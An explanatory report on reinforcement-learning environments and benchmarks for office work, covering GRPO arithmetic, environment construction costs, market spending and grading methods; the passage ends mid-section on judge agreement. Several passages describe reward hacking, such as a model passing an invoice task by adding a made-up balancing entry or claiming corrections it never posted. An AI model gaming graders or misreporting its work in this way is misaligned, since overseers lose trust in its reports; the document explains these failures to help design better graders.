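# Training environments and benchmarks for economically valuable work, and their effect on AI capability growth

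## What is a reinforcement-learning environment, and how does it differ from a benchmark?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI model by having it attempt tasks, scoring each attempt, and adjusting the model so that behaviour which scored well becomes more likely. An RL environment is the simulated setting for these attempts. For a model learning office work, it might be a working copy of a spreadsheet program or a customer database, filled with invented records. A benchmark is a set of tasks that developers and outside researchers use to measure what models can do. A job benchmark draws its tasks from paid occupations such as accounting or law.

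Environments and benchmarks for paid work have much the same parts, and AI companies now spend a lot of money on the environments. For a study published by the research institute Epoch AI in January 2026, Barber and Denain questioned 18 people at environment startups and AI laboratories. Barber and Denain call creating environments and tasks a key bottleneck to improving models' capabilities. Judging that claim requires knowing what the parts are and how training uses a score to change the model.

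### The parts, in one invented example

Suppose a developer wants a model to reconcile supplier invoices with a ledger, a firm's record of what it owes and has paid. The developer writes a small accounting program and fills it with the books of a fictional firm. A folder holds forty invoices for March. The ledger should match them, but the developer has planted four errors: one invoice is entered twice, one is missing, one is entered under the wrong supplier, and one is entered as €1,890 instead of €1,980. The model can search the ledger, open invoices, post corrections and write a note to the head of finance.

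The environment consists of the files and programs, the actions open to the model, and the rules that determine what each action does. If the model posts a correction, the supplier's balance must change. If it posts to a month the firm has already closed, the environment must return an error message, as real accounting software would.

A task adds an instruction and a grader to the environment. The instruction might be to reconcile the March invoices, correct any errors, and list any unresolved items in a note. The grader scores the attempt. Here a short program can compare the final ledger with the correct one. The note is harder for a program to check, so a second language model might grade it against a rubric, a written list of criteria such as "names the invoice that appears twice". *Gym-Anything* (2026), a paper on turning ordinary software into environments, describes a task as a triple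 of an environment in its starting state, an instruction, and a verification function that maps the record of what the model did to a score.

One environment can support many tasks. The same invented firm could be used for a task about the April invoices or one about chasing an overdue payment. Barber and Denain report that a single imitation of an office application may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has just one. They also warn that people in the industry use "environment" and "task" loosely. In older RL terminology, the environment includes the scoring rule, and a task is only a particular starting state.

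A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the starting state until the model ends the attempt or runs out of steps. The environment must then be reset, or the next rollout would start with a ledger that the previous one had already corrected. For this reason, *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks in areas such as finance and procurement, creates a fresh copy of its simulated company for every trial.

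A language model only takes in text (or images) and puts out text, so it also needs a harness, the software that turns "post a correction of €90 to this entry" into a change in the ledger, shows the model the result, keeps earlier steps available and stops an attempt that goes on too long. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that carry out digital work, counts the model and the harness together as the agent. A score therefore measures both together, and the same model can do better or worse under a different harness.

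*Spreadsheet-RL* (Chi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a real package, built around Microsoft Excel, that is quite close to the invoice example. Each task has a starting workbook, a written instruction, and a correct final workbook. The harness offers tools for finding cells, filling in formulas and deleting rows. The model can make several read-only requests at once but only one edit at a time, so that edits do not conflict. When the model has finished, the grader opens its workbook in Excel, recalculates the formulas and compares the relevant cells with the correct version. The whole package raised a small open model's score on an existing test, SpreadsheetBench, from 12.0% to 23.4%. Chi and colleagues attribute the gain partly to the harness and the fuller set of tools, and partly to the RL.

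### One training step

Eight copies of the accounting program start in the same state, and the model attempts the invoice task once in each. A language model picks its words partly by chance, so the eight rollouts differ. In two of them, the model finds all four errors and leaves the books correct. In the other six, it misses the duplicate, corrects the wrong supplier's account, or runs out of steps. The grader gives each success a 1 and each failure a 0. The pass rate, the share of rollouts that the grader counts as successful, is 25%.

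A raw score is not enough to set the size of the adjustment. A 1 on a task that the model always solves is no news, while a 1 on a task that it nearly always fails is worth a great deal. So the training software compares each score with a baseline, roughly what one would expect from this model on this task. An older and widely used method, proximal policy optimization, takes its baseline from a second model that learns alongside the first and is typically about as large, which makes it expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, dropped the second model and used the average score of the group. The resulting method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and its central quantity is the advantage of each rollout:

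$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here *r*<sub>i</sub> is the score of rollout *i*, *G* is the number of rollouts in the group, and *std* is the standard deviation of the scores, which measures how far they spread around their mean.

The mean reward for the eight invoice rollouts is 2/8 = 0.25. Each success is 0.75 above the mean and each failure is 0.25 below it. The standard deviation is the square root of (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8, which is about 0.433. So a success has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and a failure has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero because the formula measures each rollout relative to the group's mean.

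The software then changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make what the model wrote and did in the two successful rollouts more probable and what it did in the six failures less probable. The size of each rollout's advantage determines how strongly it affects the update. GRPO also limits how much a single update can change the model. The updated model then attempts other tasks, and the cycle repeats.

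When the score arrives only at the end, *DeepSeekMath* assigns credit crudely, giving every token (a word or fragment of one) in the rollout the same advantage. If the final ledger is correct, a pointless detour gets as much credit as the step that found the duplicate. The step gets more credit than the detour only across many rollouts, because detours also appear in the failures.

The same arithmetic for other numbers of successes out of eight gives:

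| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

A lone success gets a large positive advantage, and a lone failure gets a large negative one. In the top and bottom rows, all eight rollouts either fail, making the mean 0, or succeed, making it 1. Either way, every score minus the mean is 0. (The standard deviation is 0 too, so the formula as written divides zero by zero. *MedLoc-R1* (2026), which applies GRPO to medical images, adds a small constant under the square root to prevent this.) With every advantage at zero, the scores don't change the weights, so the model learns nothing from the eight rollouts the developer paid for.

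This is a practical problem because the number of training tasks a model solves on every attempt grows as the model improves. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards groups in which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails, and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of mixed groups. In its experiments on a mathematics competition, adding this filter raised accuracy from 42% to 50%, the largest gain among the changes it lists. The filter was the last change added, however, and the gain from each change might have been different in another order.

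Tasks therefore have to be difficult for the model but still within its reach. Several of the people Barber and Denain questioned wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. At a pass rate of 2%, a group of eight rollouts contains at least one success only about 15% of the time, compared with about 73% for a group of 64.

Partial credit is another solution. Suppose the grader of the invoice task awards a quarter of a point for each planted error the model corrects. Eight rollouts that all fall short may then still get different scores, such as 0, 0.25 and 0.5, and the update can use those differences. But the model can now earn reward for incomplete work, and each added criterion is another the grader can misjudge. A model may then learn reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. If the grader checked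 only that the ledger's total equals the total of the invoices, the model could pass by adding one made-up balancing entry.

Production training runs this loop at a much larger scale. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes training steps of 1,568 tasks with 16 rollouts per task, or about 25,000 rollouts before every update. Xiaomi too drops any group whose rollouts all pass or all fail.

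### Training material or test

The same accounting program, instruction and grader can serve as an RL environment or a benchmark, depending on how the score is used. In RL training, the score is used to update the model's weights. A benchmark reports the score of a finished model without updating it. Barber and Denain also mention a third use, in which a developer collects successful rollouts and trains a model to imitate them. This requires only one good rollout per task, while RL needs several that differ in score. RL is the main use, though. An employee of one environment startup estimated that it gets perhaps 10 to 20 times as many requests for RL as for benchmarks.

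A benchmark's tasks and grading should stay the same from one model to the next so that scores can be compared. The harness also affects the score, so anyone who publishes a result should name it. Most importantly, developers should keep the benchmark's tasks out of training. A model that has practised finding swapped digits in the March invoices may simply have learned where they are. This is the reason for held-out tasks, which are test tasks that developers do not use to train or tune the model.

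A held-out score is stronger evidence of general ability when the held-out tasks differ more from the training tasks. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) used one simulated company, an online seller of computer parts, as both a benchmark and a training environment. The best of the leading models tested passed 30.8% of the tasks. Training on 1,000 of the tasks raised another model, GLM 4.6, from 25.4% to 36.8% on 150 held-out tasks. The work comes from Surge AI, which sells environments and so has an interest in the result. The split was random within one company, so the held-out tasks used the same tools and simulated business as the training tasks. The gain is therefore good evidence that the model did more than memorise answers, but much weaker evidence that it would do better at another company. Xu and colleagues recommend splitting by workspace when tasks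 share files. In the invoice example, that would mean testing on a second firm's books rather than on the first firm's April invoices.

A training set and a benchmark can be similar even when they are collected separately. Chi and colleagues gathered their training problems from an online Excel forum and formatted their tasks like those in SpreadsheetBench, whose problems also come from online forums. This is legitimate, but it means that the 23.4% figure reflects practice on one kind of problem as well as general skill with spreadsheets.

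Three more terms describe what a score can and cannot tell a reader.

- **Transfer** is improvement on tasks unlike those in training. If practice on invoices also makes a model better at payroll, or at checking a contract, the skill has transferred.
- **Construct validity** is how closely a score tracks the thing it is supposed to measure. A high score on the invoice task might reflect skill at bookkeeping, or only familiarity with one program's menus. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of its o1 model, drew this distinction when o1 outscored experts with doctorates on a set of science questions: the result showed proficiency at some problems that such experts would be expected to solve, and did not make the model more capable than them in all respects.
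- **Saturation** is the point at which top scores are so high that a benchmark no longer separates models. The same announcement set aside two standard mathematics tests, MATH and GSM8K, because recent models did too well on them.

### From mathematics to office work

RL on tasks with checkable answers became central to AI development with o1, in September 2024. OpenAI reported that the model averaged 74% on a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, where its predecessor GPT-4o averaged 12%, and that performance kept improving with more RL. Barber and Denain trace the current wave of environments to this model, which OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems. Such problems came first because they are easy to grade, and most mathematics problems need only a question and an answer key, with no simulated setting. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made a version of the method public. The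 model made 16 attempts at each question. A rule compared its final answers with the known one, and a compiler and test cases checked its code. DeepSeek did not use a trained model to grade these problems because it had found that such graders are prone to reward hacking in large runs. Office work is harder to check, and it also needs a simulated workplace. By January 2026 Barber and Denain nonetheless found enterprise workflows, such as filing expense reports, building pivot tables and updating customer records, to be a major area of growth, while one interviewee thought that mathematics might be shrinking. In the autumn of 2026 *MiMo-V2.6* described an RL run that combined coding, visual design and cybersecurity with professional workflows. For the workflows, Xiaomi had AI agents build thousands of environments from real files and local imitations of business software. The training system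 could reset each environment to a fixed starting state.

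## How is a training environment for office work built, and what does it cost?

To build the invoice environment from the previous section, a developer must write a small accounting program, learn how bookkeepers work, fill the fictional firm with believable records, write tasks, and show that each task is possible but hard. Laboratories and their suppliers do most of this work privately, and the fullest public account of it is still the study by Barber and Denain. They interviewed 18 people, half on calls and half in writing. The interviewees are anonymous, some of them sell environments, and Epoch AI published the study in a newsletter meant for informal commentary. The study's prices are those that insiders knew and chose to share around the turn of 2026.

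### Building the workplace

The builder first picks a workflow to imitate. One founder told Barber and Denain that AI labs look for work that is both valuable and quantifiable. Andrew Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who now sells training data, argues in The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* that most work depends too much on context to fit into a gradable environment. Even if one can watch a person do a job well, it is hard to know how a different approach would have turned out. Reconciling invoices is a good candidate because the ledger ends up right or wrong, but deciding whether to drop a supplier who keeps sending bad invoices is a poor one.

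The builder also needs someone who knows the job. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, distinguishes knowing how a task is done from knowing how a specific company does it using its own systems, policies and standards. (Foody runs Mercor, a large supplier of expert-made training data.) Any bookkeeper can spot a duplicate invoice, but only someone at the firm knows that corrections above €1,000 need a second signature.

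Next, the builder either copies or wraps the software. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes companies that hire overseas developers to rebuild the interfaces of sites such as DoorDash. A copy often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them for its ChatGPT Agent. The buyer pays once and reuses the copy for later models. Copies are also useful because the owners of real sites may not want AI agents there, and Amazon, for example, blocks most of them.

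Wrapping keeps the original program. A tool from the start-up HUD puts the program in a container, a sealed package that runs the same way on any machine. A server on top lists the actions the model may take and carries them out, using MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools. The developer can run many containers in parallel and log every step.

In some office environments the model calls tools of this kind, and in others it works a web browser or reads screenshots and clicks. The choice of interface affects what the model can learn. For example, a model that posts a correction directly through a tool gets no practice finding the right menu. Some business software has no interface for programs, so the model has to use the screen.

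Training on a faulty copy can penalise the model for doing the right thing, such as when the ledger fails to save a correct posting. One laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that "everyone" has an AI write a buggy website, and that a large number of environments are useless as a result. Copying every function of a commercial program would be very expensive, so builders choose which parts to simulate fully and which to mock up. The introduction to Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, an interview with two members of the start-up Prime Intellect, calls this choice the key to balancing realism against computing cost. The invoice task needs a working ledger but only a mock-up of the payroll menu. Builders can also connect several programs. Adding a messaging app, for example, would let the head of finance change the request halfway through the task.

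The fictional firm then needs records. Invented ones tend to be too tidy, so suppliers have started to buy real ones. Constantin (2026), in *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi*, reports that the training-data company micro1 plans to spend $1 billion in twelve months on operating procedures, internal documents, customer records, project histories and notes of how teams reached decisions. The company advertises payments of more than $100,000 for an ordinary partnership and more than $1 million for highly unusual data. It builds environments from these records after removing personal information "when relevant", and may rewrite some records so that they are less closely linked to the originals.

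One such archive came up for sale in the bankruptcy of Spirit Airlines. According to Shao (2026), in *Little-known AI startup Micro1 tries to trump Google's bid*, micro1 offered $12.5 million for the airline's documents, emails and data, against $10 million from Google and $7.5 million from Mercor. Flight attendants' unions and privacy advocates objected that the seller might not properly anonymise sensitive information about staff and customers. As of mid-September 2026, no court had approved a sale. Removing names, complaints and personal circumstances would protect privacy, but it would also remove some of the messy detail that makes real records worth buying. The start-up Plato instead pays professionals in fields such as accounting and human resources to rebuild their own jobs as simulations, according to *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices where AI agents learn* (Stanciuc, 2026).

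### Writing tasks and proving that they work

Software engineers build the environment, but people from the profession usually write the tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe accountants, doctors and lawyers on contracts of at least three months, who design a task, write the expected solution and specify how to score an attempt. One founder told Barber and Denain that knowledge of the field and skill at prompting models matter more for this work than training in machine learning. A task writer has to guess where current models will fail, and someone who uses them all day may guess better than an AI researcher.

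A second expert may then attempt the task without seeing the solution. This blind solve is most useful when the model never succeeds, because the task may be hard, an invoice may be missing from the folder, or the grader may be rejecting a correct ledger. If a second bookkeeper succeeds using only the instruction and files, the task is feasible.

The model's own attempts cannot settle the question as cheaply. If a model passes a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

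$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

At a pass rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98<sup>64</sup> in 64 attempts, the 73% mentioned earlier, and about 92% in 128 attempts. At 3%, 64 attempts give an 86% chance. This is why the interviewees' minimum of 2 to 3% goes with such large groups. Even after 128 attempts, one in thirteen tasks with a 2% pass rate will have produced no success. After 128 straight failures, the usual 95% confidence limit for the true pass rate is about 2.3%, so the task could still be the kind of hard task developers want.

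Developers also want tasks of varying difficulty. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested mixing tasks that the model never passes with others that it passes 5% or 30% of the time. As the model improves on the easier tasks, it starts to pass some of those it had always failed. The developer might retire a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

Tasks are probably retired at a 70% success rate because the model has at most 30 percentage points left to gain on them, and the same attempts could go to harder tasks. GRPO can still train on a task at that point, since a group of 64 attempts will almost never all succeed, so the scores still differ and change the weights. Whatever the reason for retirement, a task's useful life depends on the model. The accounting program can be used for years, but its owner must keep paying for new tasks.

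Barber and Denain's interviewees described quality control as the main obstacle to producing more tasks. One founder said experts are fairly easy to find but hard to manage. A contractor may secretly have a language model write the task, which a supervisor has to notice, and good supervisors are scarce. Each grader also needs many rounds of revision to guard against reward hacking, which the interviewees consistently named as their top concern. Another founder said the company's revenue was limited only by how fast it could produce tasks of the required quality.

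### Prices

The published prices rest on quite different amounts of evidence.

| Item | Price | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One task | $200 to $2,000 | Several interviewees of Barber and Denain |
| One unusually complex software task | Up to $20,000, rarely | Interviewees |
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | One interviewee |
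| Supply contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter | Interviewees |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price | Two founders, independently |

For office work, the software can cost as much as the tasks. A $300,000 copy of an application that supports 300 tasks adds $1,000 to the cost of each task, while a $20,000 website that supports 200 tasks adds $100. Environments that support many tasks are therefore more economical, and a supplier's second customer is very profitable because the software is already built.

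That also helps explain the premium for exclusivity. A supplier that charges four to five times as much for exclusive rights earns about what it would from selling the same package to four or five laboratories. Few laboratories can afford to train at the frontier, so the premium roughly equals the value of the sales the supplier gives up. In return, the buyer keeps the package away from competitors.

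### Does a cheap task waste compute?

Laboratories pay for each task and for the computing time used in every attempt at it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimate this computing cost in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* and conclude that laboratories should pay more for each task. They write for Mechanize, a company that sells environments.

In August 2025 the attempts they saw on frontier tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens. Epoch AI had found lengths growing fivefold a year, so they projected 500,000 tokens a year later. They priced these at $15 per million, the rate that xAI then charged for text written by its Grok 4 model, and assumed 64 attempts at each task:

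$$500{,}000 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 64 = \$480$$

Developers usually use a task in several experimental and production runs, and running it five times costs $2,400 in total. Erdil and colleagues argue that data and compute complement each other, so a laboratory that spends a lot on one and very little on the other wastes most of its money. A laboratory about to spend $2,400 running a task should not buy a bad one for $100 to save money.

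The estimate is a product of four numbers, and all four are uncertain:

| Assumption changed | Compute per task |
| --- | --- |
| None | $2,400 |
| 100,000 tokens per attempt instead of 500,000 | $480 |
| 16 attempts instead of 64 | $600 |
| 128 attempts instead of 64 | $4,800 |
| $5 per million tokens instead of $15 | $800 |
| One use instead of five | $480 |
| 100,000 tokens and 16 attempts | $120 |

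The number of attempts is the easiest figure to check. Erdil and colleagues attribute 64 attempts per question to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek's paper reports 16, and Xiaomi also used 16 in 2026. Still, 64 is realistic for very hard tasks, as the calculation at a 2% pass rate shows.

The price is probably too high for this purpose. It measures what the developer could earn by selling the same computing time, which is the right measure only if customers would buy all of it. It is also the price of text the model writes, but a good part of an office transcript is text the model reads, such as invoices and error messages, for which developers generally charge less. The length of 500,000 tokens is a projection, and longer attempts won't necessarily cost more. If attempts become five times longer while tokens become five times cheaper, the cost per attempt stays the same.

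A compute cost anywhere from about $100 to $5,000 per task is therefore defensible. At the upper end, the argument for paying more for a task without faults is strong. Suppose a $200 task has a faulty grader that wastes a quarter of the $2,400 spent on running it. The loss is $600, so it makes sense to pay up to $800 for the same task without the fault. If the compute costs only $120, the fault wastes $30, and the faulty $200 task is a better buy than the $800 one, unless the fault also teaches the model something harmful.

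Even at the upper end, the argument shows that a laboratory should pay for quality as long as the improvement saves more than it costs, not that it should spend equal amounts on tasks and compute. Testing can also catch some bad tasks early. On Mechanize's figures, one attempt costs $7.50, so eight trial attempts cost $60, enough to find many of the tasks that are too easy. Expert labour is hardest to replace in finding graders that reward the wrong thing, which trials are much worse at exposing because the scores look normal.

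Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year laboratories would spend a few thousand dollars per task and move away from automatically generated tasks. Five months later, Barber and Denain put the top of the usual range at $2,000, so the spending prediction looked plausible for the best tasks. The prediction about automatically generated tasks has been less accurate, at least among developers who publish their methods.

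### Environments built by machine

Automatic task generation became established first in programming, because public code archives already contain problems, solutions and tests. Kourabi and Patel describe the pipeline behind the SWE-rebench benchmark. It starts with 450,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, and a language model writes the installation instructions for each project. The pipeline keeps a task only if at least one test fails before the change, all the tests that failed pass after it, and all the tests that passed still pass. This leaves 21,336 tasks, just under 5%. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, the largest public code archive.

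Other generators create the problem themselves. SWE-smith plants bugs in working code. According to *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such methods, *CLI-Gym* has AI agents deliberately break a working system to produce material for repair tasks. The planted errors in the March ledger follow the same idea.

Office work has no comparable archive, because records such as invoices don't come with tests. The generator therefore has to create much more, including the tools and the records. *EnvFactory* (2026) produced 85 verified environments with 842 tools, in areas including finance, commerce and office work. *EnvSched* (2026) lists EnvFactory with 953 tasks. It also lists two other systems: EnvScaler, with 191 environments and about 7,000 scenarios, and Agent World Model, with 1,000 environments built around databases.

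*AgentMercury* (Jeong, 2026) reports 4,783 environments covering 14 industries and 50 countries. It first builds a lasting world of organisations, services and records, with rules that must hold across the services, and then derives the tasks. Many other generators start from a task and build only what it needs. In the invoice firm, one rule might be that every payment in the bank account also appears in the ledger. If a model breaks that rule while fixing something else, the mistake is detectable even if no task writer thought of it.

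*WorkGenesis* (2026) instead starts from real files and turns them into 20,000 occupational tasks. The developers report that a model trained on the resulting material scored well above others of similar size on three job benchmarks, including GDPval, OpenAI's collection of tasks from 44 occupations. This is some evidence that generated office tasks can teach useful skills, though an outside group would need to repeat the test.

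Generating tasks automatically could cost much less. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) compared four ways of generating tasks for agents that work through a command line. Each used between 2.27 and 2.88 million tokens to produce 100 verified environments, or roughly 23,000 to 29,000 tokens per environment. At Mechanize's price of $15 per million tokens, that is 34 to 43 cents, several hundred times less than the cheapest task in Barber and Denain's range. The comparison favors automatic generation because it leaves out the work of designing the generator and because command-line tasks are easier to check than office tasks. But even if the true cost were a hundred times higher, the generated task would still be cheaper.

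When tasks are this cheap, choosing among them is the harder problem. *Envs-FORGE* alters existing tasks so that their difficulty is close to the current model's ability, and *EnvSched* picks informative and varied tasks from a pool during training. Both automate part of the calibration that developers otherwise do by trial and error, but neither can verify that an accountant would recognise a task as accounting. An environment can work and have reliable tests but still represent a job that nobody does, so laboratories have reason to keep paying experts even as they generate more tasks by machine.

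### Who builds environments

Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 specialist companies in January 2026. Nearly all had fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Investors have since put in more money. Plato raised $16 million in October. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million in July from backers who included people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

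The large data-labelling firms, such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, used to sell mainly human labels and now sell environments as well. Their main advantage is that they can staff a large project faster than a laboratory could hire. Mercor claims a network of more than five million experts, and in 2026 it bought Deeptune, whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications. The purchase gave Mercor the software as well as the people who write tasks for it.

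AI laboratories also build their own environments. This avoids paying a supplier's margin and keeps their training priorities secret, and they already employ the experts needed to build environments for AI research. OpenAI is assembling its own human-data team to rely less on outside firms. Anthropic has bought from more than a dozen environment companies, often as their first customer. Kourabi and Patel think that Anthropic wants many competing suppliers to push prices down, and that it requires most of them to follow set technical frameworks so that their products fit together.

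Software companies know their own products better than any imitator, and several have partnered with laboratories. Google is unusual among model developers because it already owns the spreadsheet, document and email programs that others have to copy. Kourabi and Patel also report that Google has tightened limits on automated data collection from products such as Gmail, which makes copying harder.

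Prime Intellect runs an open alternative, the Environments Hub, where anyone can share environments for training or evaluation. The company pays bounties for some of them. Open environments let small companies train models for their own products, but anyone, including a competitor, can use them.

### Total spending

The best-known figure for the size of the market comes from a September 2025 report in The Information that one buyer, Anthropic, had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Anthropic may not have gone on to spend that much, and Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates its contracts at only tens of millions of dollars a year, likely to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even $90 million growing fivefold would reach only $450 million. Wing VC invests in Bespoke Labs, a supplier, so it had no obvious reason to understate the market.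 However, its estimate covers suppliers of coding and computer-use environments, and the reported discussion may have included more.

Either sum is small beside the cost of compute. Barber and Denain compare the $1 billion with OpenAI's projected $19 billion of research compute for 2026, of which it is about 5%. For a comparison within one company, the more recent *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. The $1 billion is about 2.5% of that, although the larger sum is not limited to research.

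Figures from the second half of 2026 show rapid growth in the wider training-data business, which includes environments. Mercor's gross revenue was running at $2 billion a year in June, double the rate earlier in the year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Reportedly Explores Stake in AI Data Provider Mercor At $20B Valuation*. By November its chief executive claimed $3 billion, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. That figure is the latest month's $250 million multiplied by twelve, and it also covers evaluations and other training data. Forbes estimates that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data firms, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. This estimate doesn't separate out environments either.

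An executive at Scale AI, another large data company, said that reinforcement learning made up more than half of the company's training work in February 2026, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*).

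## How is the work graded, how do models cheat the grader, and which jobs can be graded at all?

Training makes a model do more of whatever earns a high score, so the grader determines what the model learns from a task. For paid work, developers mostly choose among program tests, checks on the final state of the simulated software, models that score the work against a rubric, and blind comparison by human experts. Developers could grade the invoice task in all four ways, and each would miss something different.

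### Four graders for one set of books

A program test runs something the model has handed in. Suppose the head of finance also asks for a small script that flags duplicate invoices. The grader can run the script on a second folder of invoices, where the developer already knows which ones are duplicates. The test costs almost nothing, gives the same result every time, and catches a script that only works on the March folder. But if no two suppliers in the second folder share an invoice number, the test will miss a script that wrongly treats such invoices as duplicates. Tests can also reject correct solutions, as some did in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. A pass is also weak evidence of quality. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many programs can pass the same tests, but some make better engineering trade-offs than others.

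A state check inspects the accounting program after the model has finished. It looks up the four planted errors, and it should also confirm that every other entry is unchanged. Otherwise a model could fix four errors, create a fifth and still pass. Any route to the correct ledger counts, which is mostly a strength, since bookkeepers work in different ways. It is a weakness when the route matters, because the final balances are the same whether a model posts a proper correction or deletes the wrong entry and types a new one, which leaves an auditor with no trail. The balances are also the same if the model guessed that €1,890 should read €1,980 without opening the invoice.

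A program can search the note to the head of finance for an invoice number, but it can't check whether the note makes sense. A model judge can do this by reading the note and scoring it against the rubric, cheaply enough for training. But it may misread the note, and it will miss whatever the rubric leaves out. If the judge sees only the note and not the ledger, it may also give credit for confidently described corrections that the model being graded never posted.

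In a blind comparison, an experienced bookkeeper reads two notes, one from the model and one from another bookkeeper, and picks the better one without knowing which is which. OpenAI's GDPval uses such comparisons. An expert notices things that nobody thought to put in a rubric, such as a note that buries the missing invoice in its last line. But the better of two notes may still be bad, and an expert who never opens the ledger may prefer the more polished one. Experts are also far too slow to grade training runs. Xiaomi's runs produce about 25,000 rollouts before every update, which would take more than 4,000 hours of expert time to grade at ten minutes each.

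A sensible developer would combine these graders, for example by giving credit for the note only when the ledger is right.

### Criteria, weights and partial credit

A rubric for the note might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Names the duplicate invoice and identifies the entry removed | 3 |
| Lists every unresolved item | 3 |
| Gives both the wrong and the right amount for the mistyped invoice | 2 |
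| Fits on one page | 1 |
| Claims a correction that the ledger does not show | −5 |

The judge answers yes or no to each criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from Scale AI, combine the answers as follows, where *w* is a criterion's weight and *g* is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

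An honest note that omits the unresolved items but meets the other positive criteria scores (6 + 5)/14 ≈ 0.79. If the note also reports a correction the model never posted, it scores 6/14 ≈ 0.43. A blank page also scores 0.43, because it fits on one page and makes no false claims.

*FinProBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of financial work from Alibaba Cloud, subtracts penalties and divides by the positive weights alone. Under this formula, the three notes score 0.67, 0.11 and 0.11. The choice of formula matters to anyone reading a benchmark score, but it makes no difference to GRPO, the training method described earlier. On any one task, the second score is the first one shifted and rescaled, and GRPO removes both changes when it subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The blank page ties with the dishonest note under either formula, so the developer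 has to change the criteria or the weights to separate them.

The choice between partial credit and all-or-nothing scoring has a much larger effect. The rubrics in FinProBench have a median of 43 criteria. Suppose a model satisfies each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others. With partial credit and equal weights, its average score is 90%. If it has to satisfy all 43 to pass, it passes 0.9<sup>43</sup> of the time, or about 1%. Real criteria overlap, so the true pass rate would be higher. All-or-nothing scoring is closer to what an employer wants from a ledger, since books with three of four errors corrected are still wrong. But at a 1% pass rate, a group of 16 rollouts contains a success only about 16% of the time, and the model learns nothing from the other groups. Developers therefore have a strong reason to give partial credit in training, even for tasks where they would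 not accept partly correct work on the job.

### Do model judges agree with anyone?

Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with the majority vote of three stronger models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On answers to medical questions, they found:

| Judge | Agreement with the panel | Wrongly credited | Wrongly refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
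| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |

Almost all of the weakest judge's errors consist of giving credit that the model didn't earn. This is worse for training than withholding credit the model did earn, because it rewards the model for something it didn't do and so trains it to do the same again. The panel's members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

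In FinProBench, four judges from different model families agreed on 89.5% of yes-or-no decisions. Some of that agreement is luck, since judges who mostly answer yes will often coincide. The usual correction is the statistic kappa, where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

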